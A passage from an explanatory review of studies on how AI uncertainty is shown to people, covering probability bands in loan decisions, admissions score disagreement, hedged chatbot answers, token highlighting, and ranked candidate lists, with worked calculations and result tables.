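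Established medical categories can cause the same problem when a model predicts them. In breast imaging, "probably benign" means a cancer risk of no more than about 2%. Humpherys and Jones imagine a model that gives a scan a 70% chance of belonging in that category, where 1% of cases are cancer, and a 30% chance of belonging in the next higher category, where 6% are. The patient's risk is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 6% = 2.5%, which is above the 2% limit for the label the model would report. With these invented rates, "probably benign" is the more likely category whenever its probability is above 50%, but the risk stays above 2% until that probability reaches 80%.

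### The case for a coarser signal

The calculations above assume that readers use exact numbers well. But people often give an AI's probability too little weight, as the fact-checkers did. When they do, a less precise signal may lead to better decisions. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) works out when this happens.

In the model, a reader chooses between two actions, such as approving or denying a loan. The reader has a private impression of each case and sees a message based on the AI's score. A designer, who wants the same outcome as the reader, chooses how to turn scores into messages and announces this in advance. The reader can have almost any bias, as long as a higher score never makes them less inclined to approve and their beliefs change smoothly. Some results also assume that a reader who sees a band forms a belief that is a weighted average of those they would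 have formed from the exact scores in it.

Suppose half of all loan applicants repay, and the AI has already taken account of everything a loan officer knows. The right policy is then to approve anyone to whom the AI gives more than a 50% chance of repaying. Without the AI, the officer would give each of two applicants a 35% chance, and the officer gives the AI's evidence half the weight it deserves, measured in log odds. If the AI gives one applicant 60% and the other 95%, the officer ends up at 40% for the first and denies the loan, but ends up at 70% for the second and approves it. If the screen showed only "above 50%" for both, the officer would end up at about 55% for each, the average of those two beliefs, and would approve both loans. The expected share of correct decisions would rise from 67.5% to 77.5%.

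The same message could mislead a more pessimistic officer. With an initial impression of 20%, this officer would end up with estimates of 23% for the first applicant and 52% for the second, and approve only the second. After seeing "above 50%" for both, the officer would estimate 38% for each and deny both, and accuracy would fall to 22.5%. A higher cutoff would suit this officer better.

Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that exact scores are best for a reader who combines evidence correctly. When a reader's beliefs are distorted and the designer knows the reader's impression of the case, dividing the scores into two bands at a single well-placed cut does better than showing exact scores. Designers rarely know that much, and without that knowledge the best single cut is close to the point at which someone relying on the AI alone would change the decision. This holds if moving the cut slightly barely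 changes who follows the message, and if those who follow it have fairly typical impressions. Even then, the theory does not guarantee that one cut will beat exact scores, so the researchers ran an experiment.

In the study, 149 loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience judged real past applications. Each made ten decisions with each of five displays and earned $0.10 per correct decision. The AI had access to everything the specialists saw in each application.

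| Display | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 67.8% |
| Exact probability of repayment | 69.8% |
| Above or below 30% | 68.8% |
| Above or below 50% | 73.8% |
| Above or below 70% | 66.6% |

The cut at 50% beat the exact probability by 4.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 0.7 to 7.3), or by 2.9 points after adjusting for differences between the applications. The researchers had predicted that this cut would do best, because correct approvals and correct denials earned the same reward. The other two cuts put the specialists' threshold inside a band. For example, "Below 70%" covered both applicants at 60%, who deserved a loan, and applicants at 20%, who did not.

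A real lender would need a cutoff other than 50%. If a default cost four times as much as a repaid loan earned, a loan would be worth making only if the chance of repayment were above 80%. With a cutoff at 50%, the upper band would include both loans worth making and loans that weren't.

The experiment also gave coarsening favourable conditions. The specialists had no useful information that the AI lacked, so anything that made them follow it more closely was likely to help. Always following the AI's prediction, with a cutoff at 50%, would have been right 82% of the time, well above the best result with a person deciding. A doctor who has examined a patient may have information the program lacks, and needs to know how strong the program's evidence is to weigh the two. Given a choice, 69 of the specialists preferred the exact probability, 45 a single cut and 35 no AI at all.

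One cut may not suit everyone, as the two loan officers showed. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that choosing each specialist's display based on past decisions would add another 2.5 points. They have registered a second experiment, *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction* (Hoong and Dreyfuss, 2025), to test personalised cuts on 200 to 300 loan staff.

In one design, Agarwal and colleagues showed their fact-checkers only three values, 24%, 57% and 81%, which were the averages for bands divided at 40% and 68%. This coarser display neither helped nor hurt accuracy.

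Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a curve showing how often people are right at each probability they see. Exact numbers are better where the curve bends upwards, and combining nearby values helps where it bends downwards. For the fact-checkers, the curve bent upwards but was close to three straight lines, so three bands were almost as good as exact numbers. The fact-checkers could also add information that the AI lacked by searching the web. The experiment does not show how people would respond to traffic-light colours or words, because the researchers displayed every band as a number to keep wording from influencing the result.

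Labels may also affect what people learn about their own judgment. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed cancer, then practised with an AI that was right about 94% of the time. Some saw only its category for each cell, while others saw either its original, cautious probabilities or a well-calibrated version that was usually close to 0% or 100%. When the novices later worked alone, those who had seen the cautious probabilities were better calibrated than before, with their calibration error falling from 0.063 to about 0.04 (zero is perfect). The other two groups did not improve, so replacing a label with well-calibrated probabilities will not necessarily teach people to judge uncertainty.

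### Two equally accurate scores for the same applicant

A single score can also hide uncertainty that comes from the choice of model. Two models with similar overall accuracy can give the same person quite different scores, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Someone who sees only one model's score cannot tell from it what the other would have given.

In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested whether this affects real decisions, using 19,545 applications to a highly selective US university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. They built two models to predict admission from the same kinds of information, including grades, courses, essays and activities, but not standardised test scores or recommendation letters. They trained Model 1 on one earlier year of applications and Model 2 on two. On 2020–21 applications that neither model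 was trained on, their AUCs were almost equal, at 0.869 and 0.878.

Admissions officers saw each model's prediction as a decile from 1 to 10, with 10 for the applicants most likely to get in. The two models put 73.2% of applicants in different deciles, with an average difference of 1.49 deciles across all applicants. Some of this disagreement came from the bands, because two nearly identical probabilities can fall on either side of a cutoff. In about 45% of the disagreements, the two deciles were next to each other.

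For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the officers saw, and the officers did not know which model it came from. When the models disagreed, it was therefore random whether an applicant's file showed the higher or the lower score. This let the researchers measure the effect of a better score without deliberately giving anyone a worse prediction.

| Applicants | Number | Effect of showing the higher score on admission (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
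|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 gave the higher score | 7,166 | +0.29 | −0.65 to +1.23 |
| Model 2 gave the higher score | 7,139 | +0.56 | −0.34 to +1.46 |
| All disagreements | 14,305 | +0.42 | −0.23 to +1.07 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence that the score shown affected admission. Among applicants on whom the models disagreed, about 4% were admitted when officers saw the lower score. The estimated increase from showing the higher score was only 0.42 percentage points, but that is about a tenth of the 4% rate, and the top of the interval would be an increase of more than a quarter. Officers were therefore not simply following the score, but it may still have influenced admission enough to matter to applicants.

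The effect might be larger when the scores were further apart. The paper's breakdown by size of gap has the wrong sign for applicants whom Model 1 rated higher, as its own admission rates show. Combining the two groups with the signs corrected gives these results:

| Gap between the two scores | Applicants | Admission rate with higher score shown | With lower score shown | Difference in points (95% interval) |
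|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 decile | 6,375 | 4.6% | 5.1% | −0.5 (−1.6 to 0.5) |
| 2 deciles | 3,880 | 4.9% | 3.7% | +1.2 (0.0 to 2.5) |
| 3 deciles | 2,213 | 4.0% | 1.6% | +2.4 (1.0 to 3.8) |
| 4 deciles | 1,156 | 3.7% | 3.3% | +0.4 (−1.7 to 2.5) |
| 5 deciles | 462 | 0.4% | 4.7% | −4.3 (−7.2 to −1.4) |
| 6 deciles | 164 | 2.4% | 1.2% | +1.2 (−2.9 to 5.3) |

If officers relied on the score, the effect should grow with the gap. It grows up to three deciles, then disappears and reverses. The reversal at five deciles depends on only about 12 admitted applicants. With so many comparisons, chance could explain part of the pattern, but the increase at three deciles is large enough to weaken the conclusion, based on the overall average, that the score had no influence.

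The experiment also could not vary the score when both models put an applicant in the same decile. About 9% of these applicants got in, and they made up more than 40% of everyone admitted. Officers might have treated some of these applicants differently after seeing exact probabilities, especially in the top decile, which could include both unlikely and near-certain admissions.

Lee and colleagues offer several reasons why the scores had so little influence. The officers were experts who were accountable for their decisions. They had other evidence, including recommendation letters that were not given to the models. The university had also told them to treat the score as a rough guide for organising their work, and the deciles gave only a coarse indication of an applicant's chances. These conditions applied to every application, so the experiment cannot show which of them limited the scores'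 influence.

Expertise alone is unlikely to be the explanation, because Dreyfuss and Hoong's loan specialists were also experienced, and their accuracy still depended on which cutoff they saw. But those specialists had only a handful of facts about each applicant and were making hypothetical decisions. The officers' richer evidence is therefore a more likely reason, though the two settings differ in too many ways to be sure. Coarse display is a weaker explanation, since a difference of three deciles is easy to see.

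It is also unclear from the study's design whether officers ignored the scores or used them but discounted any that clashed with the rest of the file. Applicants with higher scores were admitted more often, but this would have happened even if nobody had looked at the scores, because the models predicted admission from much the same information the officers read. To find out, the university could have withheld the score from some files at random and shown exact probabilities instead of deciles on others.

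## Uncertainty expressed in words and highlighted text

Chatbots and AI search engines mostly answer in prose, where the only sign of doubt may be a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but". Unlike a probability, a hedge has no fixed value, and its effect on readers depends on its wording, which part of the answer it covers and the reason it gives for the doubt.

### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

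In an early large experiment on hedges, *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people in the US eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them all search the web. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers that the researchers had collected from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, four right and four wrong. One of these groups saw the answers without hedges. In the other two, a random half of the answers opened with a hedge, which was personal for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

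| | No AI | AI without hedges | Personal hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |
| Accuracy, all questions | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 77.9% | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% |
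| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 64.7% | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% |

Personal hedges significantly lowered agreement with the AI and confidence in it, and raised accuracy, compared with unhedged answers. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction, none of them significant. But when Kim and colleagues compared the two wordings directly, only willingness to use the system differed significantly. The experiment shows that personal hedges can raise accuracy, but not that they raise it more than impersonal ones.

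Hedging lowered agreement more in the impersonal group, from 84.7% of unhedged answers to 70.9% of hedged ones, than in the personal group, where it fell from 79.5% to 73.4%. The personal hedge's advantage came largely from answers without a hedge. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, people in the personal group were right 43.6% of the time, against about 33% in both the impersonal group and the group that never saw a hedge. People may have taken "I'm not sure" as a reason to be warier of the whole system, and "It's not clear" as a reason to doubt one answer.

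People's own explanations fit this reading. In the personal group, 20.7% attributed the doubt to limitations of the AI, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group. People in the impersonal group more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question.

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was right. Accuracy probably rose because the hedges prompted people to check answers with a web search, which can help separate right answers from wrong ones. In the personal group, people said they had relied on their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. The group without AI, which searched for almost every answer, was still the most accurate.

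### Marking the whole answer, its reasoning or single words

A long answer can be reliable in one sentence and doubtful in the next, and a single hedge at the start doesn't show which sentences are doubtful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether marking uncertainty more precisely helps. They recruited 192 people in the US, nearly all with university degrees and none in medical jobs. Participants saw eight medical questions with answers from OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. They could follow links in each answer or use a search panel beside it.

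The researchers split participants into four groups of 48, all of which saw the same answers. One group saw no uncertainty. Another saw a single percentage for the whole answer, which the model had supplied on request, as a red bar. A third saw a diagram that broke the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, with a percentage for each ("relation-level" uncertainty). The fourth saw "token-level" uncertainty, in which darker red shading marked words that the model had been less likely to choose. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that a language model produces one at a time. For a word made of *k* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₖ, the uncertainty was

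$$u = 1 - \exp\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p_i\right)$$

A word made of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 therefore has an uncertainty of 40%. This figure describes the model's choice of word, not the truth of the claim. When the probability is split between "doctor" and "physician", each word gets a lower probability, even if the sentence is true either way. *Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which programmers worked more efficiently when highlights marked code likely to be wrong, but gained nothing from highlights based on the model's word probabilities.

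| | No marks | Whole answer | Relations | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Agreed when it was right | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Agreed when it was wrong | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
| Accuracy | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

Token marks significantly raised agreement with the AI (odds ratio 1.62). Agreement rose by about 6 percentage points whether the AI was right or wrong. The AI was right on half the questions, so the gains and losses in readers' accuracy cancelled out. If the AI had been right on 90% of the questions, the same change would have raised readers' accuracy by about 5 points, but they would have been no better at spotting errors.

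Whole-answer and relation marks did not significantly change agreement or accuracy. They lowered people's confidence in their own answers, by 0.23 and 0.40 standard deviations respectively. The marks were meant to convey doubt about the AI, but confidence in the AI's answers hardly differed between the groups.

Relation marks also reduced outside checking. People who saw them clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% without marks, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. They were also more likely to say that their answer relied on the AI (74% compared with 68%).

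The three displays differed in how finely they divided the answer, but also in how they estimated uncertainty and which graphic they used. Villavicencio and colleagues allowed these extra differences because they wanted to test displays as designers would really build them. The effect of the relation marks could therefore come from the argument diagram rather than the percentages in it. The study also made more than 30 comparisons with the unmarked group, enough for one or two to look significant by chance, so the agreement result for token marks needs to be replicated.

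### When a warning replaces checking

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the relation diagram for "internal verification", judging the answer without leaving the page and feeling less need to look elsewhere. One participant saw no reason to check because the tool seemed to have summarised all the important information. A diagram that lists objections can make an answer look as if someone has already checked it. But the same model wrote the answer, the objections and the percentages, so an error about a disease could affect all three.

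People who saw relation marks cut back on searching more when the AI was right than when it was wrong. They searched on 16% of questions when it was right and 34% when it was wrong, the latter being about the same as the unmarked group's overall rate. Many of the searches they skipped would have confirmed a correct answer. Even so, they accepted wrong answers as often as people without marks did.

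Highlighting doubtful claims can help people catch more errors if they check those claims first and then keep going, but it can lead them to catch fewer if they stop there. Suppose a report makes 100 claims, of which 20 are wrong, and a program highlights 16 claims, of which 8 are wrong. The highlights are informative, since half the highlighted claims are wrong compared with one in seven of the rest. Someone who checks 50 claims at random will find about 10 errors. Checking only the highlighted claims will find 8, with about a third of the work. Checking the highlighted claims and 34 others will find about 13.

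U-Lens, which Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built and described in a paper of the same name, is designed to help with that decision. It groups doubtful passages into items to inspect, ranks them by priority and suggests what to do about each. In a test, 18 people with a limited budget for checking verified text more efficiently and directed their effort better with U-Lens than with ordinary confidence cues. The sample was small, but the result fits the arithmetic above.

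### Longer answers and perceived confidence

Prose without hedges or highlighting also conveys confidence. To measure how much, Steyvers and colleagues asked 301 people to read a model's explanation of its answer and estimate the probability that the answer was right. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025 (UC Irvine, 2025).

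The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.75 for PaLM 2 and 0.78 for GPT-4o. People who read the explanations scored 0.59, 0.60 and 0.59, not much better than guessing. They also overestimated how often the models were right. The size of the overestimate depended partly on the questions. The researchers deliberately included many that the models answered with low confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% right, so equally trusting readers would look better calibrated on easier questions.

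In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. Readers judged answers most likely to be correct when they included "I am sure", less likely with "I am somewhat sure", and least likely with "I am not sure". They also judged longer answers more likely to be correct. The shortest versions were a bare statement of about 9 words, and the longest had a median of between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model. Readers were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with the long versions (AUC 0.54) than with the bare statements (0.57).

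The researchers then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these cases, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones than with the default explanations. Readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, because they could see that the model might be wrong but rarely knew the right answer. The researchers selected these cases from existing data, and no participant used a system whose wording consistently followed its confidence, so the result does not show how much readers might learn from one.

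Error detection may not steadily improve or worsen as answers get longer. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) found that people judged medium-length answers more accurately than short ones, but long answers brought no comparable benefit.

The content of an AI's message can matter more than its length. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), 210 people in the UK judged recordings of a puzzle game in which a player asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to place a particular piece but could not see which piece it chose. With the AI's original messages, participants accepted 78% of wrong moves and 79% of right ones. Adding a precise description of the chosen piece made the messages only about five words longer on average, but cut acceptance of wrong moves to 57% and left acceptance of right ones unchanged. The AI sounded just as confident as before.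 Participants could check the description against the piece requested, whereas those in Steyvers and colleagues' study mostly lacked the knowledge to check a longer explanation.

### Doubt from chance and doubt from ignorance

A display can also state why an AI output is uncertain. The uncertainty may be aleatoric, which means it comes from chance or from unmeasured differences between cases. It may also be epistemic, which means it comes from gaps in the system's knowledge, for instance when its training data included few similar cases.

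The difference should matter to anyone who has their own knowledge of the subject. Suppose a buyer and an AI both estimate the sale price of a house. The standard error of their estimates of the typical price for such houses is $30,000 for the buyer and $10,000 for the AI, and their errors are independent. Individual sales vary around the typical price with a standard deviation of $40,000. The best combined estimate gives the AI a weight of 30² / (30² + 10²) = 0.9. The variation between sales doesn't enter the formula, because it affects both estimates equally.

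If the AI's two figures were swapped, so that its standard error was $40,000 and sale prices varied by only $10,000, its total uncertainty would still be about $41,000 and a plain price range would look the same. But the best weight for the AI's estimate would fall to 30² / (30² + 40²) = 0.36. The buyer should therefore discount the estimate much more when most of the uncertainty comes from error in the estimate itself than when most of it comes from chance variation in prices.

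Holstein and colleagues tested whether people distinguish uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to a lack of knowledge. In each of two experiments, 80 people estimated house prices, saw a price range from a simulated AI and revised their estimates. The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved their estimates towards the middle of the range. In the first experiment, half the participants were told that the width of the range came from "data uncertainty" (chance) and half that it came from "knowledge uncertainty". All had completed a tutorial and passed a test on the idea. People relied less on wider ranges, but the stated cause made no significant difference. Reliance fell somewhat faster with width when the cause was a lack of knowledge, as it should, but this difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.08).

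In the second experiment, some participants saw separate ratings, from "very low" to "very high", for uncertainty due to chance and uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. Going from the lowest to the highest rating reduced reliance by 27 points for chance and 24 for lack of knowledge, again with no significant difference between the two. Separate ratings did not change average reliance compared with a single range, but in an exploratory analysis, people more often rejected the advice outright when either rating was high.

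People moved much less towards the AI's estimate when their first guess already fell inside the price range it gave. When the AI is less certain, its range is wider and contains more people's first guesses, so they can mistake its uncertainty for confirmation that they were right.

*More Than Confidence Scores* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2026) did find a difference between the two kinds of uncertainty. In the experiment, 240 people predicted health insurance costs. Showing either kind reduced reliance compared with showing none, and uncertainty from randomness in the data reduced it more than uncertainty from limited knowledge. According to the house-price calculation, the reverse should hold for people with useful knowledge of their own.

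The two studies give little reason to expect that readers will respond correctly to the cause of an AI's uncertainty when they are told it. Holstein and colleagues had only 40 people in each group, so they could have missed a moderate effect. Their participants also saw just four facts about each house, so they had little other information to use if they rejected the AI's advice, whatever the cause of the uncertainty. An estate agent who knew the street might make better use of a warning that the AI had seen few similar homes.

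### Whether more hedging makes reading safer

Hedges may make readers more cautious and so less likely to accept errors. Kim and colleagues found that even randomly placed hedges raised accuracy, which gives some support to having AI systems hedge more. But their AI was wrong half the time, and caution does more harm when an AI is usually right, because more of the answers readers doubt are correct.

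On yes-or-no questions, where rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one, the effect of hedges is

$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-q)\,h_W\,d_W - q\,h_R\,d_R$$

Here *q* is the share of the AI's answers that are right, *h_W* and *h_R* are the shares of wrong and right answers that have a hedge, and *d_W* and *d_R* are how much a hedge lowers acceptance of each. In Kim and colleagues' exploratory analysis, the impersonal hedge lowered acceptance of wrong answers by about 15 points and of right answers by about 12. If hedges are equally common on wrong and right answers, they raise accuracy only when the AI is right less than about 57% of the time. For the personal hedge, the limit is around 70%. These figures are rough and leave out the extra caution towards unhedged answers that personal hedges seemed to cause.

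Hedges help more on wrong answers than on right ones. If an AI is right 90% of the time, the same impersonal hedge would have to be about seven times as common on wrong answers as on right ones to help. By default, models fall well short of that. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found hedges in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, a ratio of little more than two, and an AUROC of only 0.56. At that ratio, impersonal hedges would stop helping once the AI was right about 74% of the time.

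The case for hedging is stronger when errors are dangerous. If accepting a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the same hedges would reduce total harm as long as the AI was right less than about 97% of the time. A medical chatbot could therefore have good reason to use hedges that would only annoy users of a trivia app.

Poelitz and colleagues directly tested the placement of hedges by adding them to the piece descriptions in their puzzle study. In one version, the researchers, who knew which moves were wrong, put hedges on about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. In another, a hedge appeared whenever the AI's stated beliefs about which piece the person meant were spread widely enough across the pieces. On the moves in this study, those beliefs were no better than chance at separating right from wrong (AUROC 0.5).

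| | Original message | With description | Description, hedges on wrong moves | Description, hedges from AI's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How confident the AI sounded (0 to 100) | 85.5 | 85.7 | 58.5 | 56.6 |
| Accepted right moves | 79.0% | 78.6% | 73.7% | 60.1% |
| Accepted wrong moves | 78.3% | 57.1% | 36.4% | 50.2% |

The two hedged versions used the same wording and sounded about equally unsure. Compared with the description alone, well-placed hedges reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points and of right moves by 5. Hedges based on the AI's beliefs reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 7 points and of right moves by 19, so people became more cautious but worse at telling right moves from wrong ones.

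Only 36% of these moves were right. At that rate, the description alone would raise correct choices from 43% to about 56%. Adding hedges based on the AI's beliefs would lower the figure to 54%, even though caution should help when most moves are wrong. With the well-placed hedges, it would be 67%, but no real system could copy them because, unlike the description, they depended on knowing which moves were wrong.

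Language models often don't say how they interpreted an ambiguous question. *Wrong with Confidence* also tested questions that a model could answer only by assuming what they referred to. The models stated their assumption or mentioned the missing context in only 27 of 471 answers. When an answer names the election it assumed, someone who asked about "the election" can easily correct a wrong guess, which they can't do if the model only says "I'm not sure."

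## Ranked lists and sets of possible answers

An AI system can show several possible answers instead of hedging a single one. A ranked list orders them by score. A prediction set leaves out the answers that score too low and may show the rest in no particular order.

### How often the order is right

Suppose a hiring program scores two applicants 0.82 and 0.80, and the recruiter sees only who came first. The scores are imprecise estimates of how well each applicant suits the job. If their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √2, or about 0.071. With nothing else known about the applicants, the chance that the first is really the better one is

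$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{0.82 - 0.80}{0.071}\right) = \Phi(0.28) \approx 0.61$$

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. For a 95% chance that the order is right, the gap would have to be about 0.12, as it is between 0.82 and 0.70. The recruiter's list would look the same in both cases.

Knowing more about the applicants as a group can make their order less certain. If their true suitability also varies with a standard deviation of only 0.05, much of the difference between any two scores is probably due to chance, and the 61% falls to 58%.

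When some scores are less reliable than others, the order can even be wrong. Suppose suitability averages 0.60 across all applicants, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The program has processed few CVs like the first applicant's, so the error in that applicant's score of 0.82 has a standard deviation of 0.10. The error in the second applicant's score of 0.80 has a standard deviation of only 0.02. The best estimate of each applicant's suitability lies between their score and the average, and it is closer to the average when the score is less reliable. The estimates are 0.71 for the first applicant and 0.79 for the second, and the probability that the second is the better candidate is about 87%.

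Longer lists leave more room for error. If a third applicant scores 0.78 and all three errors again have a standard deviation of 0.05, each applicant could hold any of the three places:

| Score | Chance of being best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 51% | 31% | 18% |
| 0.80 | 31% | 38% | 31% |
| 0.78 | 18% | 31% | 51% |

The applicant at the top of the list now has only about an even chance of being the best of the three.

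### Rank probabilities on a hiring platform

Nair, Vejsbjerg and colleagues (2025), in *Humble AI in the real-world*, calculated probabilities like these for a widely used hiring platform. They could run the platform's scoring program but not look inside it, so they measured how much its scores changed when they randomly hid parts of an applicant's profile. Repeating this gave a range of scores for each applicant. They then ran a simulation that drew one score per applicant and ranked everyone, many times over. If an applicant came third in 12% of these rankings, the probability of third place was 12%.

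The researchers summarised each applicant's results by the average rank across the draws, which they call the expected rank, and by the entropy

$$H_i = -\sum_j p_{ij} \log p_{ij}$$

where *p_ij* is the probability that applicant *i* takes rank *j*. Entropy is zero for someone who always takes the same rank, and it rises as the probability spreads over more ranks. It averaged about 3.2 across the jobs they examined. If they used natural logarithms, that is as uncertain as being equally likely to take any of about 25 ranks.

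For each of 16 job advertisements with an assumed pool of 1,000 candidates, Nair and colleagues compared two lists of 50 names, one ordered by the program's single score and the other by expected rank. They measured agreement by dividing the number of people on both lists by the number on either. Converting their figures back into people gives results like these:

| Job | Candidates on both lists of 50 |
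|---|---|
| Pharmaceutical warehouse associate | 41 |
| Office administrator | 24 |
| ReactJS developer | 12 |
| Sales executive | 1 |
| Business development and sponsorships manager | 0 |

The median was 13. Two lists of 50 drawn at random from the same 1,000 people would share 2.5 names on average, so the lists for the last two jobs overlapped no more than expected by chance.

Nair and colleagues conclude that most candidates are indistinguishable and that a ranking by single scores can be arbitrary. The wide spread of ranks supports this if hiding parts of a CV is a good way to measure the program's error. The disagreement between the lists is weaker evidence. When errors are equally large for everyone, ordering people by expected rank gives the same order as the scores, as in the three-applicant example, where the expected ranks are 1.7, 2.0 and 2.3. For the lists to differ as much as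 they did, hiding information must have affected some candidates much more than others. For example, an applicant for a driving job might mention a licence only once and drop down the list in every draw that hides it. Those drops would show how much the score depends on the licence, even though there is no doubt that the applicant has one.

The researchers also tried their method on invented data with a known true ranking. Adding random noise to the true scores made the ranking less accurate, and averaging ranks over many draws recovered most of the accuracy. Averaging works well there because the draws are centred on the true scores. With a real CV, every draw comes from the same program, and if it undervalues foreign degrees, it will probably do so in nearly all of them.

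Nair and colleagues showed a prototype to 30 people, including recruiters, other hiring specialists and policy makers, in a half-day workshop. A switch turned on the uncertainty features, which sorted the main list by expected rank and added a second list of candidates whose ranks were highly uncertain (high entropy). The specialists liked the general idea. But one participant warned that a separate list could mislead recruiters into blaming candidates for uncertainty in the program's ranking, so that someone with an unusual CV might look like a risky hire. The researchers suggest that mixing the two groups in one list would avoid this. Recruiters would then need another way to see whose rank was uncertain.

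The specialists also said that recruiters have little time for detailed reviews. Recruiters infer qualities that a CV does not state, for example taking a focus on results as a sign of structured thinking, and software is likely to miss such signals. Hiding and restoring parts of a profile cannot reveal uncertainty about signals that the program never uses. The study did not test hiring outcomes, so it does not show whether recruiters would choose different people with the new display, or whether those people would do the job better.

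### Why people choose whatever comes first

Adding ranks changes what readers choose, even when they can already see the scores. Chun and Larrick tested this in seven studies in *The Power of Rank Information*, which the American Psychological Association summarised in *Ranked lists skew decision-makers' choices toward top option* (2021). In one experiment, people saw six restaurants with ratings for food, service and overall quality. Some also saw the restaurants' ranks, which they knew were based only on the overall ratings and so added no new information. Among people who saw only the ratings, 30% chose the restaurant with the highest overall rating, compared with 42% of those who also saw the ranks.

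The same thing happened when people chose gyms, drain cleaners and job candidates. It also happened when the options were labeled "#3" to "#8", so the top option did not need to be number one. Chun and Larrick found a similar pattern in 70 years of basketball records. Sports journalists were more likely to vote a player onto the all-NBA team if he had led the league in points, rebounds or assists than if he had a similar overall record but led in none of them. The journalists may simply have valued those statistics, but in the experiments the researchers assigned the ranks deliberately.

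One explanation is that people pay more attention to the top option. Chun and Larrick found that participants spent more time reading about it, and so learned its strengths while overlooking those of the others. In the restaurant experiment, a lower-ranked restaurant had the best food, and someone who cared mainly about food could easily miss this. *Performance rankings reduce cognitive processing of underlying performance information* (Hohensinn, Willems and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar effect, in which a ranking distracts people from the detailed results behind it.

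People might believe that the top option in a ranked list is certainly better. Novarese and Wilson (2013), in *Being in the Right Place*, tested a related idea by randomising the order of new economics papers in email alerts. Economists were disproportionately likely to download the paper at the top, but the researchers rejected the explanations that readers took its position as a sign of quality or grew tired of choosing as they went down the list.

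People's choices reveal little about how certain they are. If hiring either applicant costs the same, a recruiter who thinks the first has a 51% chance of being better should still choose the first. To find out whether a ranking makes recruiters overconfident, a researcher would have to ask them how likely the first applicant is to be better than the second, and compare their answers with the 61% that the scores support. Printing "61%" beside the list could correct a recruiter who believed 95%. It would help less if the recruiter never opened the second applicant's file, which might contain something more important than a difference of 0.02.

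### The length of the list

People also judge a rank by how near it is to first place, even when the lists have different lengths. In eight experiments, Barnea, Moon and Silverman (2026), in *How rank position and list length shape people's evaluations*, found that people preferred an employee ranked 3rd of 12 to one ranked 6th of 24, though both were in the top quarter. More than 4,400 people took part, according to Bocconi University's *Second out of 8 or Fourth out of 16?*. Managers with hiring experience had the same preference, even when they compared the two candidates side by side. When participants made a real choice between two identical black pens, most took the one ranked 2nd of 8 over the one ranked 4th of 16.

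A slight preference for the shorter list can be reasonable. If both teams are random samples of the same workforce, the person ranked *k*th of *n* is on average *k*/(*n* + 1) of the way down that workforce. This gives 23.1% for 3rd of 12 and 24.0% for 6th of 24, so the employee from the smaller team is probably slightly better. But people also preferred a water bottle from a shorter list when its percentile was worse than the other bottle's, which is harder to defend.

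The preference for options from shorter lists weakened when Barnea and colleagues drew attention to how many others each option outranked. Vanderbilt University's *Why Shorter Lists Win* gives the example that someone ranked 6th of 24 is ahead of 18 people, while someone ranked 3rd of 12 is ahead of nine. When managers saw percentiles instead of ranks, they no longer favoured the employee from the shorter list. Percentiles make lists of different lengths comparable, but they don't show how far apart two people's scores are or how reliable those scores are.

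### When position depends on earlier choices

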